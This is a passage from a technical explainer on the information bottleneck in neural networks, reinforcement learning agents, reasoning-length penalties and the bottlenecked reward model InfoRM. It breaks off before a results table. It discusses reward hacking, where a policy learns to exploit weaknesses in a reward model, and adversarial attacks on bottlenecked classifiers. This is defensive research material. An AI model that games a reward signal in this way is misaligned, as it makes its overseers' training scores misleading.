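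The gap is an average over training sets. L is the number of layers that lose information, η is a constant below 1 that reflects how much information survives each of those layers, and |Z| is the number of values Z can take. σ describes the spread of the loss, and σ = 0.5 is enough for a loss between 0 and 1.

The logarithm of I(X;Z) cannot belong in the formula. At 1 nat it is zero, so the formula gives no generalisation gap however few examples there are. Below 1 nat it is negative, so the square root has no real value. A successful bottleneck would end up in this range, since a Z that held only the labeller's verdict would carry at most 0.69 nats.

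Miao and colleagues cite *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning* (2022), a paper about estimating a vehicle's motion from its cameras and sensors, for the proof. The theorem in that paper has I(X;Z) without a logarithm. ln |Z| appears only in a corollary, which follows because I(X;Z) can never exceed ln |Z|. The extra logarithm looks like a copying mistake, and it remains in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later version of the work.

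The last term is also a problem. Miao and colleagues use a Gaussian Z, which takes infinitely many values, so ln |Z| is infinite and the right-hand side gives no finite bound. The odometry paper avoids this by rounding Z to a fine grid and assuming that its coordinates stay within fixed limits. The resulting bound depends on the number of dimensions of Z and not on β, so it might justify using fewer dimensions but not a heavier penalty.

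Correcting the logarithm does not rescue the argument. The η factor comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose bound contains I(D;W), the information between the whole training set and the learned weights W. To replace this with I(X;Z), the odometry paper assumes that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the weights. It then states

I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;prediction) = I(X;W) + H(X|W)

The right-hand side equals H(X) by the definition of mutual information. Z therefore has to keep everything about the input under this assumption, so a bound that relies on it can't show the benefit of keeping less. The paper acknowledges that the assumption "can be conservative" for real data. For a reward model it is false, since many different answers can get the same score.

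The assumption can't just be dropped either. For the one-bit memorising encoder, with 10,000 examples and σ = 0.5, the corrected formula gives an upper bound of 0.006 on the generalisation gap, but the true gap is 0.5. Evidence that InfoRM helps reward models has to come from experiments.

### Whether ordinary networks compress by themselves

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks trained without any information penalty go through two phases. The layers first quickly gain information about the label, then lose information about the input over a much longer period. If this happened in networks generally, it might explain why large ones generalise.

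Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. According to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, Saxe's group found no such loss in common networks with ReLU activations, which have no upper bound. They traced the earlier result to activation functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, and to sorting the activations into bins. As the weights grow during training, more tanh units output values close to −1 or 1, and these values share the outermost bins. The binned estimate therefore falls, even though the exact activations may still distinguish every input.

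Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) then proved the result described earlier, that for deterministic networks with strictly increasing activations the true I(X;Z) is either infinite or constant, so it can't fall in a second phase. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the clustering that binned estimates detect is real and may well matter for generalisation, but it concerns distances rather than mutual information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still repeats the two-phase account as background, without mentioning the dispute.

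This dispute doesn't settle whether a developer should add a penalty. A VIB's encoder adds noise, so I(X;Z) is finite and training can lower it. Compression could help even if ordinary networks generalise without it, and if they already compress, an explicit penalty might or might not add anything. Only comparing models trained with and without the penalty can show whether it helps.

Comparisons of models with and without the penalty show small gains. At the best penalty weight in each sweep, the 2016 VIB's error rate was about 0.25 percentage points below an ordinary network's on MNIST, and 1.25 points below the same model's without the penalty on ImageNet. The original ImageNet network, which had no bottleneck, was slightly better than both ImageNet models, with 80.4% accuracy against the VIB's 80.12%. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results slightly overstates the penalty's benefit.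 In the odometry paper, a camera-only model with a bottleneck had a translation error of 0.060 m, against 0.066 m for the standard model, when both predicted motion at the end of a short clip. The bottleneck model also had an extra component that took in earlier positions, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Altered inputs

All the bounds above assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness experiments drop that assumption, so they are closer to the conditions a reward model faces during reinforcement learning, when a policy is trained to produce answers that score well.

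The standard test uses adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a mistake. The attacker usually follows the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input. A VIB could plausibly resist such attacks because the penalty keeps the encodings close together relative to the noise, so a small change in the input should produce a change in Z that the noise mostly hides.

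Alemi and colleagues tested whether VIBs resist adversarial attacks in their 2016 paper. On MNIST, they tried to make networks classify the first ten zeros in the test set as ones. Small changes to the images fooled the ordinary networks. Against VIBs with a reasonably large β, the attack often failed within its step limit, and when it succeeded it needed larger changes. On ImageNet, they tried to make networks label 30 correctly classified photographs as soccer balls. This always worked on the ordinary networks but failed on 13 of the 30 for the VIB. The attack still changed the VIB's answer on all 30, so the bottleneck made it harder to force a chosen label but not much harder to cause an error.

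In 2020, Fischer and Alemi reported improvements with the conditional version on larger image networks, under both gradient-based attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

Lower mutual information probably doesn't explain these results. According to Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, Amjad and Geiger argued that any robustness is a side effect of the variational loss. That fits the point about scrambling, because I(X;Z) doesn't depend on how the encodings are arranged, while the KL term for a Gaussian prior depends directly on their distances and noise.

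The adversarial results have not held up well. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues re-examined bottlenecked classifiers using a wider range of attacks. They concluded that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that obfuscated gradients had probably inflated the earlier results. A gradient is obfuscated when it gives the attacker no useful direction even though a small change to the input would fool the classifier. This criticism does not apply to the results on blur and noise, because those corruptions are made without using gradients.

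The encoder's noise did not reliably indicate unusual inputs when the odometry paper corrupted its test data and recorded the average variance of Z. On KITTI, a set of driving videos, replacing the motion-sensor readings with random noise raised the variance from 0.0101 to 0.0106. Replacing every camera image with random noise left it at 0.0101, so a monitor based on this variance would have missed the complete loss of the camera.

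Obfuscated gradients would do little to protect a reward model. The policy learns from the scores of the answers it samples and doesn't need the reward model's gradient, so it can still find a weakness that a gradient attack misses.

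## When the task term is reward instead of label prediction

An agent is a program that chooses actions, and it usually has no label for the right one. It receives a reward, a number that depends on the situation and the action. The bottleneck carries over if expected reward replaces I(Z;Y):

maximise E[r(X,A)] − β I(X;A)

X is the state the agent observes, and A is its action. I(X;A) is zero if the agent picks actions with the same probabilities in every state. If a network computes Z from X and the agent picks A from Z alone, I(X;A) cannot exceed I(X;Z), so the rate in a VIB loss is an upper bound on both.

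Tishby and Polani developed this trade-off for living organisms in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. Processing information uses scarce resources, so they asked how much reward an organism can collect when those resources are limited. Rubin, Shamir and Tishby studied the same trade-off in a 2012 chapter, *Trading Value and Information in MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent whose actions affect both its reward and its next situation. *A space of goals* (2021), a later study of agents with limited information, cites the chapter.

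Using reward as the task term changes the meaning of β. In label prediction both terms are in nats, and a Z that carries no information about the input is always optimal once β reaches 1. With reward, β is measured in reward per nat, so no such threshold holds for every task. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

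### The best rule for a single decision

Write π(a|x) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x, and p(a) for the action's overall frequency, averaged over situations. The information used is then the average of ln[π(a|x)/p(a)]. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(a|x), while keeping the probabilities in each situation summing to one, gives

r(x,a) − β ln[π(a|x) / p(a)] = c(x)

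where c(x) is the same for every action. Solving for π(a|x) gives the optimal rule:

π(a|x) = p(a) exp(r(x,a)/β) / N(x)

Dividing by N(x), the sum of p(a) exp(r(x,a)/β) over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent starts from its usual mix of actions, p(a), and shifts towards those that have high reward in the current situation, with a larger shift when β is smaller.

The rule and p(a) depend on each other, so a program computes them in turn until they stop changing. Tishby and Polani use a version of this procedure, which comes from the theory of lossy compression. For a single decision the objective is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. Every action has to start with a positive frequency, because the rule keeps a frequency of zero at zero.

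### Two situations and two actions

Suppose two situations are equally likely and the agent has two actions. Matching the action to the situation earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. By symmetry each action has an overall frequency of one half, and the rule reduces to

P(match) = exp(1/β) / (exp(1/β) + 1)

The expected reward equals this probability. The information used is 0.69 nats minus the entropy of the choice in a given situation.

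| β | Expected reward | Information used (nats) | Reward − β × information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the situation earns 0.5. The curve of reward against information starts there, rises almost vertically, and then gradually flattens until it reaches 1 at 0.69 nats. Reward rises by an average of 2.1 per nat over the first 0.11 nats, 0.69 per nat between 0.11 and 0.33 nats, and 0.37 per nat between 0.33 and 0.60 nats. Over the last 0.09 nats, which remove the final 2% of errors, it rises by only 0.20 per nat. As with the earlier trade-off curves, β is the slope at the chosen point.

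At β = 1, perfect matching would score 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than guessing. In this example, the optimal agent still reads something at any finite β, because the curve is vertical at its left end.

That changes when one situation is more common. If it occurs 90% of the time, an agent that always takes the matching action gets an average reward of 0.9 without using any information. Adding the other action is worthwhile only when β is below 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. Above that threshold, the best agent ignores its situation completely. At β = 0.5, the optimal agent uses 0.33 nats when the situations are equally common and none when they are split 90 to 10. An information penalty can therefore make an agent ignore rare situations while its average reward stays high.

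### When actions change what comes next

Over many steps, the total future reward minus β times the future information replaces r(x,a) in the rule. Tishby and Polani compute this total recursively, one step ahead at a time. They tested the method in a small maze where the agent lost 1 point for every step until it reached the goal. Their β multiplies reward and is the reciprocal of the β used here. With a large β, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to reach the goal. As β fell, its routes became shorter. As β approaches zero, the method prefers, among equally short routes, the one that needs the least information.

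Their measure counts both the information the agent reads and the information in the environment's response to each action. They did not develop a version that counts only what the agent reads, leaving that to later work.

Penalising the use of information can change which policy is best. In the maze experiments of *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017), the best policy depended on the weight of the information penalty and, at a fixed weight, on how close the deadline was. The optimisation also gets harder. *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (2025) points out that the sequential problem is not convex, so a method can converge to a solution that is not the best.

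### Limiting what an agent uses about its goal

A developer can put the bottleneck on only part of the input. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents that receive a new goal G in each episode, such as an object to find, and charged them only for using the goal:

maximise E[r] − β I(A;G|X)

The encoder receives the observation X and the goal, and outputs Z. The decoder receives Z and X, so only facts about the goal need to pass through Z. The penalty in the code is the KL divergence from the encoder's output to a standard Gaussian prior, as in VIB.

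An agent trained this way acts the same way for every goal unless a goal-specific action increases reward enough to outweigh the information penalty. For example, following a wall incurs no penalty, but choosing a branch at a junction may require knowing where the goal is.

Goyal and colleagues trained agents to find an object in a grid of nine small rooms and tested them on larger ones. The percentages show how often the agents succeeded:

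| Agent | Larger rooms | Largest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| Bottleneck architecture, β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| Bottleneck architecture with the charge | 81% | 61% |

The control with β = 0 shows that the architecture alone made things worse. In a different maze game, agents trained on a 6 × 6 grid reached the goal in 64% of 11 × 11 mazes, compared with 47% for the best alternative, over three random seeds.

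They also used the trained encoder to guide a new agent's exploration by giving it a bonus for visiting places where the KL is high. In mazes with five rooms, the new agent succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the best standard exploration method. With three rooms, two standard methods did slightly better, at 95% compared with the new agent's 90%.

The gradient of the first-stage objective has two parts. One lowers the KL in the current state, and the other steers the agent away from later states where it would need a lot of goal information. For the second part, the paper gives a modified reward that adds β times the KL. An implementation should subtract this term instead, to match the objective and the paper's explanation of the gradient. Adding it is correct only for the exploration bonus.

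### Generalising to new levels

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, put the whole observation through the bottleneck. Their loss for the policy is

loss = −E[advantage × log q(a|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

The loss is the VIB loss with an action in place of the label and each example weighted by the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average from that state. The full method adds the usual loss for predicting future reward and a bonus for varied actions.

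Igl and colleagues justify the loss by treating the advantage-weighted data as a probability distribution over states and actions. The weighted data can't literally be one, because advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, which makes the normalising constant zero. The loss still makes sense as an ordinary policy-gradient loss plus a penalty on the rate.

Noise can cause a problem for an agent that it doesn't cause for a classifier with fixed data, because the agent collects its own data and a random slip can end a game before the agent reaches anything useful. Igl and colleagues propose using the mean of Z while playing and while estimating future reward, so that noise enters only some of the policy updates.

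They tested the combination on two tasks:

- In Multiroom, an agent crosses one to three rooms to reach a goal, and the layout is new in every episode. The bottlenecked agent solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other methods solved fewer than 3% and none. These figures are averages over 30 seeds.
- In Coinrun, a platform game, agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones of the highest difficulty. The bottlenecked agent did better than one with only weight decay and altered training images, while adding dropout or batch normalisation to those two made results worse. This test had three seeds.

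On Coinrun, mixing noisy and noiseless updates also worked better than noiseless updates alone. Without noise, the KL term amounts to a penalty on the squared size of the means, so the noise itself seems to have helped. But the agent plays with the mean of Z, and the rate does not limit how much information the mean carries. The result is therefore good evidence for this way of training an agent, but weaker evidence that the trained agent uses few nats.

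*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gradually raised β, as described earlier. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the resulting policy still worked when physical parameters were more than ten times larger than in training.

### Making observations predictable

Most of what a camera shows was already predictable from the previous frame. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, use this to save information. They maximise reward subject to a budget on the information between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of representations. In place of a fixed latent prior they train a model m that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. With φ for the encoder, the reward at each step becomes

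r + λ [ln m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) − ln φ(zₜ₊₁|xₜ₊₁)]

λ has the role of β, and the program adjusts it to meet the budget. If m predicts the next representation as precisely as the encoder specifies it, the two logarithms cancel on average and the new observation is free.

An agent can lower this penalty by choosing situations that are easy to predict, which a classifier with a fixed dataset can't do. In a driving simulation, heavily compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres.

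Eysenbach and colleagues compared methods at equal bit rates. With 0.3 bits per observation on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, their method reached a return of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which can remember past observations, reached 1,978, and bottlenecks that compress each observation separately reached about 530. Much of the apparent loss from compression can therefore come from penalizing the agent repeatedly for information it could have predicted.

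The researchers also prove that if the agent stops observing and relies on predictions, its expected return falls by at most R_max √(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information budget in nats. Once C reaches 2, the bound is at least R_max and therefore uninformative. Ten equally weighted observations at 0.3 bits each are enough to exceed that budget. The experiments are more informative. As the researchers withheld a growing share of observations, the compressed policies kept more of their reward than the alternatives. Compressed policies for a four-legged robot also coped better with a heavier body and with less friction. These tests do not involve gradients, so obfuscated gradients cannot explain the results. The researchers acknowledge that policies with few bits often get less reward on the training task.

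A standard bottleneck can also discard details that an agent needs. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) added the VIB penalty to a robot policy trained with a prediction loss, and success fell. On one group of tasks, the features still identified the task 99.9% of the time, but the robot completed it only 33.6% of the time. A single prior for all inputs does not distinguish details that matter for the current instruction from those that don't. Fixing the number of visual tokens and letting the instruction determine what they represent raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%.

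### Charging a language model for its reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and often penalize long traces. A limit on length is already a rough limit on information. *FOCUS* (2026), which shortens the history a language-model agent keeps, states that if each token takes at most h nats to encode, B tokens hold at most hB nats.

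*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) penalizes each token during reinforcement learning so that users can control effort. The penalty shrinks exponentially as the effort setting rises. The best length is where one more token raises the chance of solving the problem by exactly the size of the penalty. If that gain also shrinks exponentially with length, equal steps in the effort setting add equal numbers of tokens, which is the roughly linear behaviour the design aims for.

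Penalizing every token equally discourages crucial steps as much as filler. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two methods that address this. One reduces the penalty on hard prompts, measuring difficulty by how often sampled answers are correct. The other penalizes only the tokens beyond the shortest prefix that reaches the right answer.

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, derive a charge from the bottleneck. With X as the prompt, Z as the reasoning trace and Y as the correct answer, they maximise

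I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z)

The first term is conditional on X because the model can look back at the prompt while it writes its answer, so the trace only needs to supply what the prompt doesn't make readily available. In training, a checked answer replaces this term, and a second language model Q, which never sees the prompt, provides the charge:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + β Σ ln Q(zₜ | earlier tokens of the trace)

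Each token lowers the reward by β times its surprisal, −ln Q. With β = 0.00005, a 5,000-token trace averaging 1 nat per token would lower the reward by 0.25. When Q gives every token the same probability, the formula becomes an ordinary length penalty.

The expected penalty is larger than the information it is meant to limit, because surprisal averages to the rate plus H(Z|X), the randomness in the trace for a given prompt. Massoli and colleagues rely on the entropy bonus in many reinforcement learning algorithms to offset H(Z|X). Without a bonus of matching size, the model is also penalized for varied wording that carries no information about the prompt. The penalty also doesn't cap how much information the final answer takes from the prompt, because the answer can draw on the prompt directly.

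Their main comparison used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and averaged five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Surprisal, β = 0.00005 | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| Surprisal, β = 0.00015 | 45.7% | 4,814 |
| Surprisal, larger Q | 44.7% | 3,370 |
| Penalty for missing a target length | 39.7% | 2,334 |

The length-penalty model wrote much shorter traces than the others, so the last row is not a fair comparison of penalizing surprisal with penalizing length. Massoli and colleagues also trained models with a uniform penalty per token and compared models with similar trace lengths. Those trained with the surprisal penalty were 3.9 points more accurate on DeepScaleR, with average lengths 2% apart, and 1.6 points more accurate on a model called DLER-1.5B, with lengths 1% apart. Phrases that mark redundant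 reasoning also became rarer per token, so the surprisal penalty changed the content of the traces as well as their length.

This comparison matters because shortening can raise accuracy by itself. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained models with several methods of length control and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. As traces grew longer, the most common answer kept improving, but individual answers varied more around it. So a gain over an uncompressed model is not evidence that counting nats works better than counting tokens.

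*DLER* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, gives another reason for caution. It cut output length by more than 70% and surpassed the accuracy of earlier methods with the crudest length penalty, cutting off traces at a fixed length. It attributes the poor results of other length penalties to bad optimisation. Massoli and colleagues started some of their runs from DLER models, and the surprisal penalty still raised DLER-1.5B's accuracy from 43.7% to 45.0% while making traces 6% shorter. Its advantage over a well-trained length penalty therefore looks real but small. Two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems each, and individual gains on them are about as large as the standard error.

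The choice of Q limits the method. A weak Q assigns all tokens about the same probability, so the penalty again depends mostly on length. A Q from another model family may split text into different tokens and penalize formatting.

Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, start from a similar objective but use a different training term. They want reasoning that depends little on the details of the prompt and is informative about the answer, and their β multiplies the answer term. Computing their bound would require generating extra traces with the correct answer supplied, so they approximate it with each token's advantage multiplied by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that point. The added term encourages varied choices where the advantage is positive and discourages them where it is negative.

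The approximation, which weights entropy by advantage, raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on three mathematics contests from 31.5% to 33.7% with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 40.6% to 42.7% with another. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered both scores. These figures use the best checkpoint of each run, and averaging the ten best checkpoints gives gains of 2.7 and 1.6 points. Because the approximation no longer bounds I(X;Z), the results support weighting entropy by advantage but are weak evidence about whether the model used less information from its prompt.

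Some work uses similar formulas to penalise a different quantity. *Learning to Think* (2025) rewards each stage of reasoning for its gain in correctness and subtracts β times the information that the model's parameters absorb. This penalty is closer to the I(φ;D) term in the generalisation bounds than to a limit on the information the model takes from a prompt.

### Two KL penalties that limit different things

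The policy KL penalty in RLHF leads to an optimal rule that looks almost the same as the one above. For a prompt x and a response y,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / N(x)

In the policy KL penalty, the reference model's probability π_ref(y|x) replaces the overall frequency p(a). Because π_ref(y|x) depends on the prompt, while p(a) is the same in every situation, the policy penalty limits how far the model's behaviour moves from the reference, whereas a KL penalty on a representation limits the information a network takes from its input.

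The policy penalty also bounds information if the reference cannot see the input. For a reference ρ(a) that behaves the same way in every situation,

E[KL(π(a|x)‖ρ(a))] = I(X;A) + KL(p(a)‖ρ(a))

The penalty splits in the same way as the rate, with actions in place of representations, so it is at least as large as the information used. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the link in terms of habits. If the prior behaviour is fixed, the penalty is a KL divergence from it, and if the prior adapts to the agent, the penalty becomes the information rate.

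Nothing similar holds when the reference sees the same input as the policy. The two-situation example shows how far apart the numbers can be:

| Policy | Reference | Policy KL (nats) | Information used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches 98% of the time | Coin flip | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always takes action 1 | Coin flip | 0.69 | 0 |
| Matches 98% of the time | Matches 98% of the time | 0 | 0.60 |
| Coin flip | Matches 98% of the time | 1.33 | 0 |

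When the reference is a coin flip, the KL penalty is at least as large as the information the policy uses about the situation. If the reference instead depends on the situation, a policy can use 0.60 nats of information with no KL penalty, and a policy that uses none has the largest penalty in the table.

In RLHF, a low policy KL is not evidence that a model ignores irrelevant details of a prompt. The reference model normally receives the full prompt, and a policy identical to it has a KL of zero even if its answers repeat the prompt word for word. Conversely, a policy that responds to every prompt with the same refusal uses no information about the prompt, but its KL is large if the reference would have answered.

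In an intermediate case, the reference receives only part of the input, and the penalty bounds the use of the rest. In Goyal and colleagues' objective, the default behaviour depends on the observation but not on the goal, so the KL measures only the use of the goal. Massoli and colleagues withhold the whole prompt from Q, so their surprisal penalty bounds information about the prompt. This also penalizes useful content, because a good answer to a specific question is improbable under a model without the question.

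Developers can combine the two penalties, but the weights are not interchangeable. Experiments with bottlenecked reward models have compared their effects.

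## Building a reward model with a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues built the reward model InfoRM by placing a VIB between a language model and its score. They published the design in 2024 and extended it in October 2025 in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The method needs only small changes to an ordinary reward model, but the same β can produce very different amounts of compression, depending on how the code computes the penalty.

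### From the language model to the score

An ordinary reward model turns the language model's last hidden state into a score with one linear layer. InfoRM puts a short random vector between the two:

1. The language model reads the prompt and one response and outputs a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
2. A linear layer turns the hidden state into K means and K standard deviations. Miao and colleagues tried K = 32, 64 and 128.
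3. The program draws z = μ + σ × ε, with fresh Gaussian noise ε.
4. A small network turns z into the score.

With K = 128, the linear layer has about a million weights, a tiny addition to seven billion. The language model itself is part of the encoder, and training adjusts it together with the new layers. A minimal version looks like this:

```
for each minibatch of (preferred, rejected):
    for x in (preferred, rejected):
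        h = last_token(language_model(x))
        mu, log_var = split(linear(h))          # K numbers each
        z = mu + exp(0.5 * log_var) * standard_normal(K)
        score[x] = small_network(z)
        kl[x] = 0.5 * sum over K of (mu^2 + exp(log_var) - 1 - log_var)
    task = -log sigmoid(score[preferred] - score[rejected])
    loss = mean of (task + beta * (kl[preferred] + kl[rejected]))
    update all weights to reduce loss
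```

The two responses need independent noise. If they shared the same ε and had similar σ, the noise would cancel in the score difference under a linear decoder, and the bottleneck would do little. The KL should come from the same token position as the score, since the score never uses the other positions.

The preference term needs a minus sign in the loss, as above. Miao and colleagues' equations define the term as log σ(…), which training should maximise, but their pseudocode adds it to β times the KL to get a loss, which training minimises. Code that copied both literally would train the reward model to prefer the rejected responses.

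The encoder should start with σ near 1. With K = 128 and β = 0.1, the low-noise start discussed earlier would give a penalty of about 115 nats per pair, while perfect predictions can reduce the loss by only 0.69 nats.

To prevent overfitting, Miao and colleagues trained for a single pass over the comparisons, with 64 pairs per update and a learning rate of 0.000005. Their simulated experiments used about 20,000 comparisons, so one pass took only about 310 updates. A developer who raises β gradually therefore has to finish raising it within a few dozen updates.

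### Deriving the loss

Miao and colleagues start from the conditional objective that Fischer proposed:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

Here X is a pair of responses with their prompt, Z is the pair of vectors computed from them, and Y records which response the labeller preferred. The two responses have to be in random order, because if the preferred one always came first, Y would never vary and Z could carry no information about it.

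Substituting I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), as before, gives

(1 + β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

Dividing by 1 + β gives the ordinary bottleneck with weight β/(1 + β), which is 0.091 for β = 0.1 and 0.0099 for β = 0.01.

To reach a loss they can compute, Miao and colleagues drop the term β I(Z;Y). It is never negative, so what remains is a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y) ≥ I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

For a two-way label, the dropped term is at most β ln 2, or 0.069 nats at β = 0.1. Without it, InfoRM trains on the ordinary bottleneck objective with weight β, which compresses slightly more than the conditional objective it started from. The conditional notation makes no other difference. A penalty that used the label would need one latent prior for preferred responses and another for rejected ones, like Fischer's separate prior for each class.

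The decoder and the latent prior then replace the two remaining terms with bounds, as in any VIB. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b,

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + β [ KL(a) + KL(b) ]

Each KL measures how far one response's encoding is from a standard Gaussian. Adding the two KLs introduces no further approximation, because the two encodings have independent noise and the prior treats the two responses as independent.

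The bottleneck discourages the encoder from keeping facts about the prompt unless they help to compare answers. Suppose z recorded the topic of the question, and the topic raised both scores by the same amount. The Bradley–Terry loss would stay the same, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, but the penalty for recording the topic would apply to both responses.

### How many bits the penalty allows

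As noted earlier, a model that ignores its input has a total loss of H(Y), which is ln 2 here. The best model cannot do worse, and its preference loss cannot be negative, so on average

KL(a) + KL(b) ≤ (ln 2) / β nats = 1/β bits

The limit is 10 bits per pair at β = 0.1, 100 bits at 0.01 and 1,000 bits at 0.001. Since the rate is an upper bound on the information, Z can't carry more than this about the two responses. Ten bits per pair is 5 bits per response, enough to distinguish 32 equally common kinds of answer. That allows fine-grained grading of a response but describes very little of its text.

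Inconsistent labels lower the limit because they make part of the preference loss unavoidable. Miao and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some of their simulated experiments. With those labels, even a perfect judge of quality would have a preference loss of at least 0.81 bits, which leaves at most 0.19 bits for the penalty. At β = 0.1, the limit falls from 10 bits per pair to 1.9.

This applies to the expected loss over all comparisons people might make. A network that memorises its training pairs can reach a lower training loss and keep more information.

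A simplified example shows how far the optimum lies below these limits. Suppose each response has a single quality value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Labellers compare the qualities of two responses with Gaussian errors, which are large enough that the best possible accuracy is 74%. The encoder outputs a noisy one-dimensional copy of the quality, and training chooses the noise that maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

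| β | Limit with consistent labels (bits per pair) | Limit with 25% flipped | Kept in the example | Accuracy in the example, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19 | 4.4 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 189 | 7.7 | 74% |

At β = 0.1 the noise hides much of the difference in quality between two responses. A developer who switches the noise off after training gets 74% accuracy at every β below about 0.15, because the means still rank the responses in the right order. Above that value, the best Z in this example carries no information about the input.

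### What β = 0.1 means in InfoRM

The table assumes the code sums the KL over the K dimensions. InfoRM's equations imply a sum, but its pseudocode doesn't specify how to compute the KL. If the code averages over 128 dimensions instead, a nominal β of 0.1 is equivalent to a β of 0.00078 on the summed KL, and the limit rises from 10 bits per pair to 1,280.

It is also unclear whether InfoRM still adds noise when it scores responses. The 2024 equation for the score includes the noise term ε, and the pseudocode uses the same function to obtain z in training and in scoring. But in the 2025 version, the formula for encoding a policy's responses has no noise term.

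On comparisons like those it was trained on, InfoRM's reported accuracy was about 74%, the same as an ordinary reward model's. In the simplified example, summing the KL at β = 0.1 and scoring with the noise on would lower accuracy to 64%. So InfoRM may average the KL or score with the mean, or one pass of training may leave its encoder short of the optimum. The example is too crude to tell these apart, so anyone reusing the settings should check the released code to see whether the KL is summed or averaged and whether scoring uses the mean.

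At least one personalised reward model already scores with the mean. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes Variational Preference Learning, which represents a user's tastes with a Gaussian vector. It samples the vector during training and sets the variance to zero during evaluation "for consistency". The drawback of scoring with the mean, as explained earlier, is that the rate doesn't limit the information in the mean.

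A developer can measure how much this matters by computing held-out accuracy with sampled vectors and again with means. If the results are close, the noise hides little that affects the ranking. If accuracy is much higher with the means, the scores rely on distinctions the noise was supposed to hide.

### The settings Miao and colleagues tried

In their 2024 search, Miao and colleagues tried β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and K = 32, 64 and 128. To compare settings, they trained a policy against each reward model and asked GPT-4 whether the policy's answers were better than the starting model's. β = 0.1 and K = 128 gave the best results.

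The two values are the strongest penalty and the largest vector in the grid, so the 2024 search didn't test whether stronger compression would do better.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* lists the same three weights, with sizes of 128 and 256, and again recommends β = 0.1. One appendix reports that reward hacking disappears when β is 0.1 or more, which suggests that the researchers also tested a larger β. They chose 0.1 to avoid discarding useful information. The absence of reward hacking is not enough to justify a weight, because a policy would also have nothing to exploit in a reward model that kept no information about its inputs.

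The result for K is hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages the KL over dimensions. If it sums, a larger vector only gives the encoder more dimensions to use. If it averages, going from 32 to 128 dimensions also cuts the weight on each dimension's KL to a quarter, so the difference between sizes would partly reflect the weaker penalty.

Adding β = 0.3 and β = 1 to the grid could resolve both problems. These values would test stronger compression, and the control at β = 1 would also show whether the compression penalty is averaged over the 128 dimensions. If it is, its real weight would be only 0.0078, and the model should still predict well.

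### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

For the 2025 version, Miao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and InfoRM on four language models. The training data were Anthropic's public comparisons, in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. They then tested the reward models on held-out comparisons from the same source and on four unfamiliar sets. RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections built for testing reward models, TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and HelpSteer contains ratings of helpfulness. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary model, then InfoRM's, in per cent:

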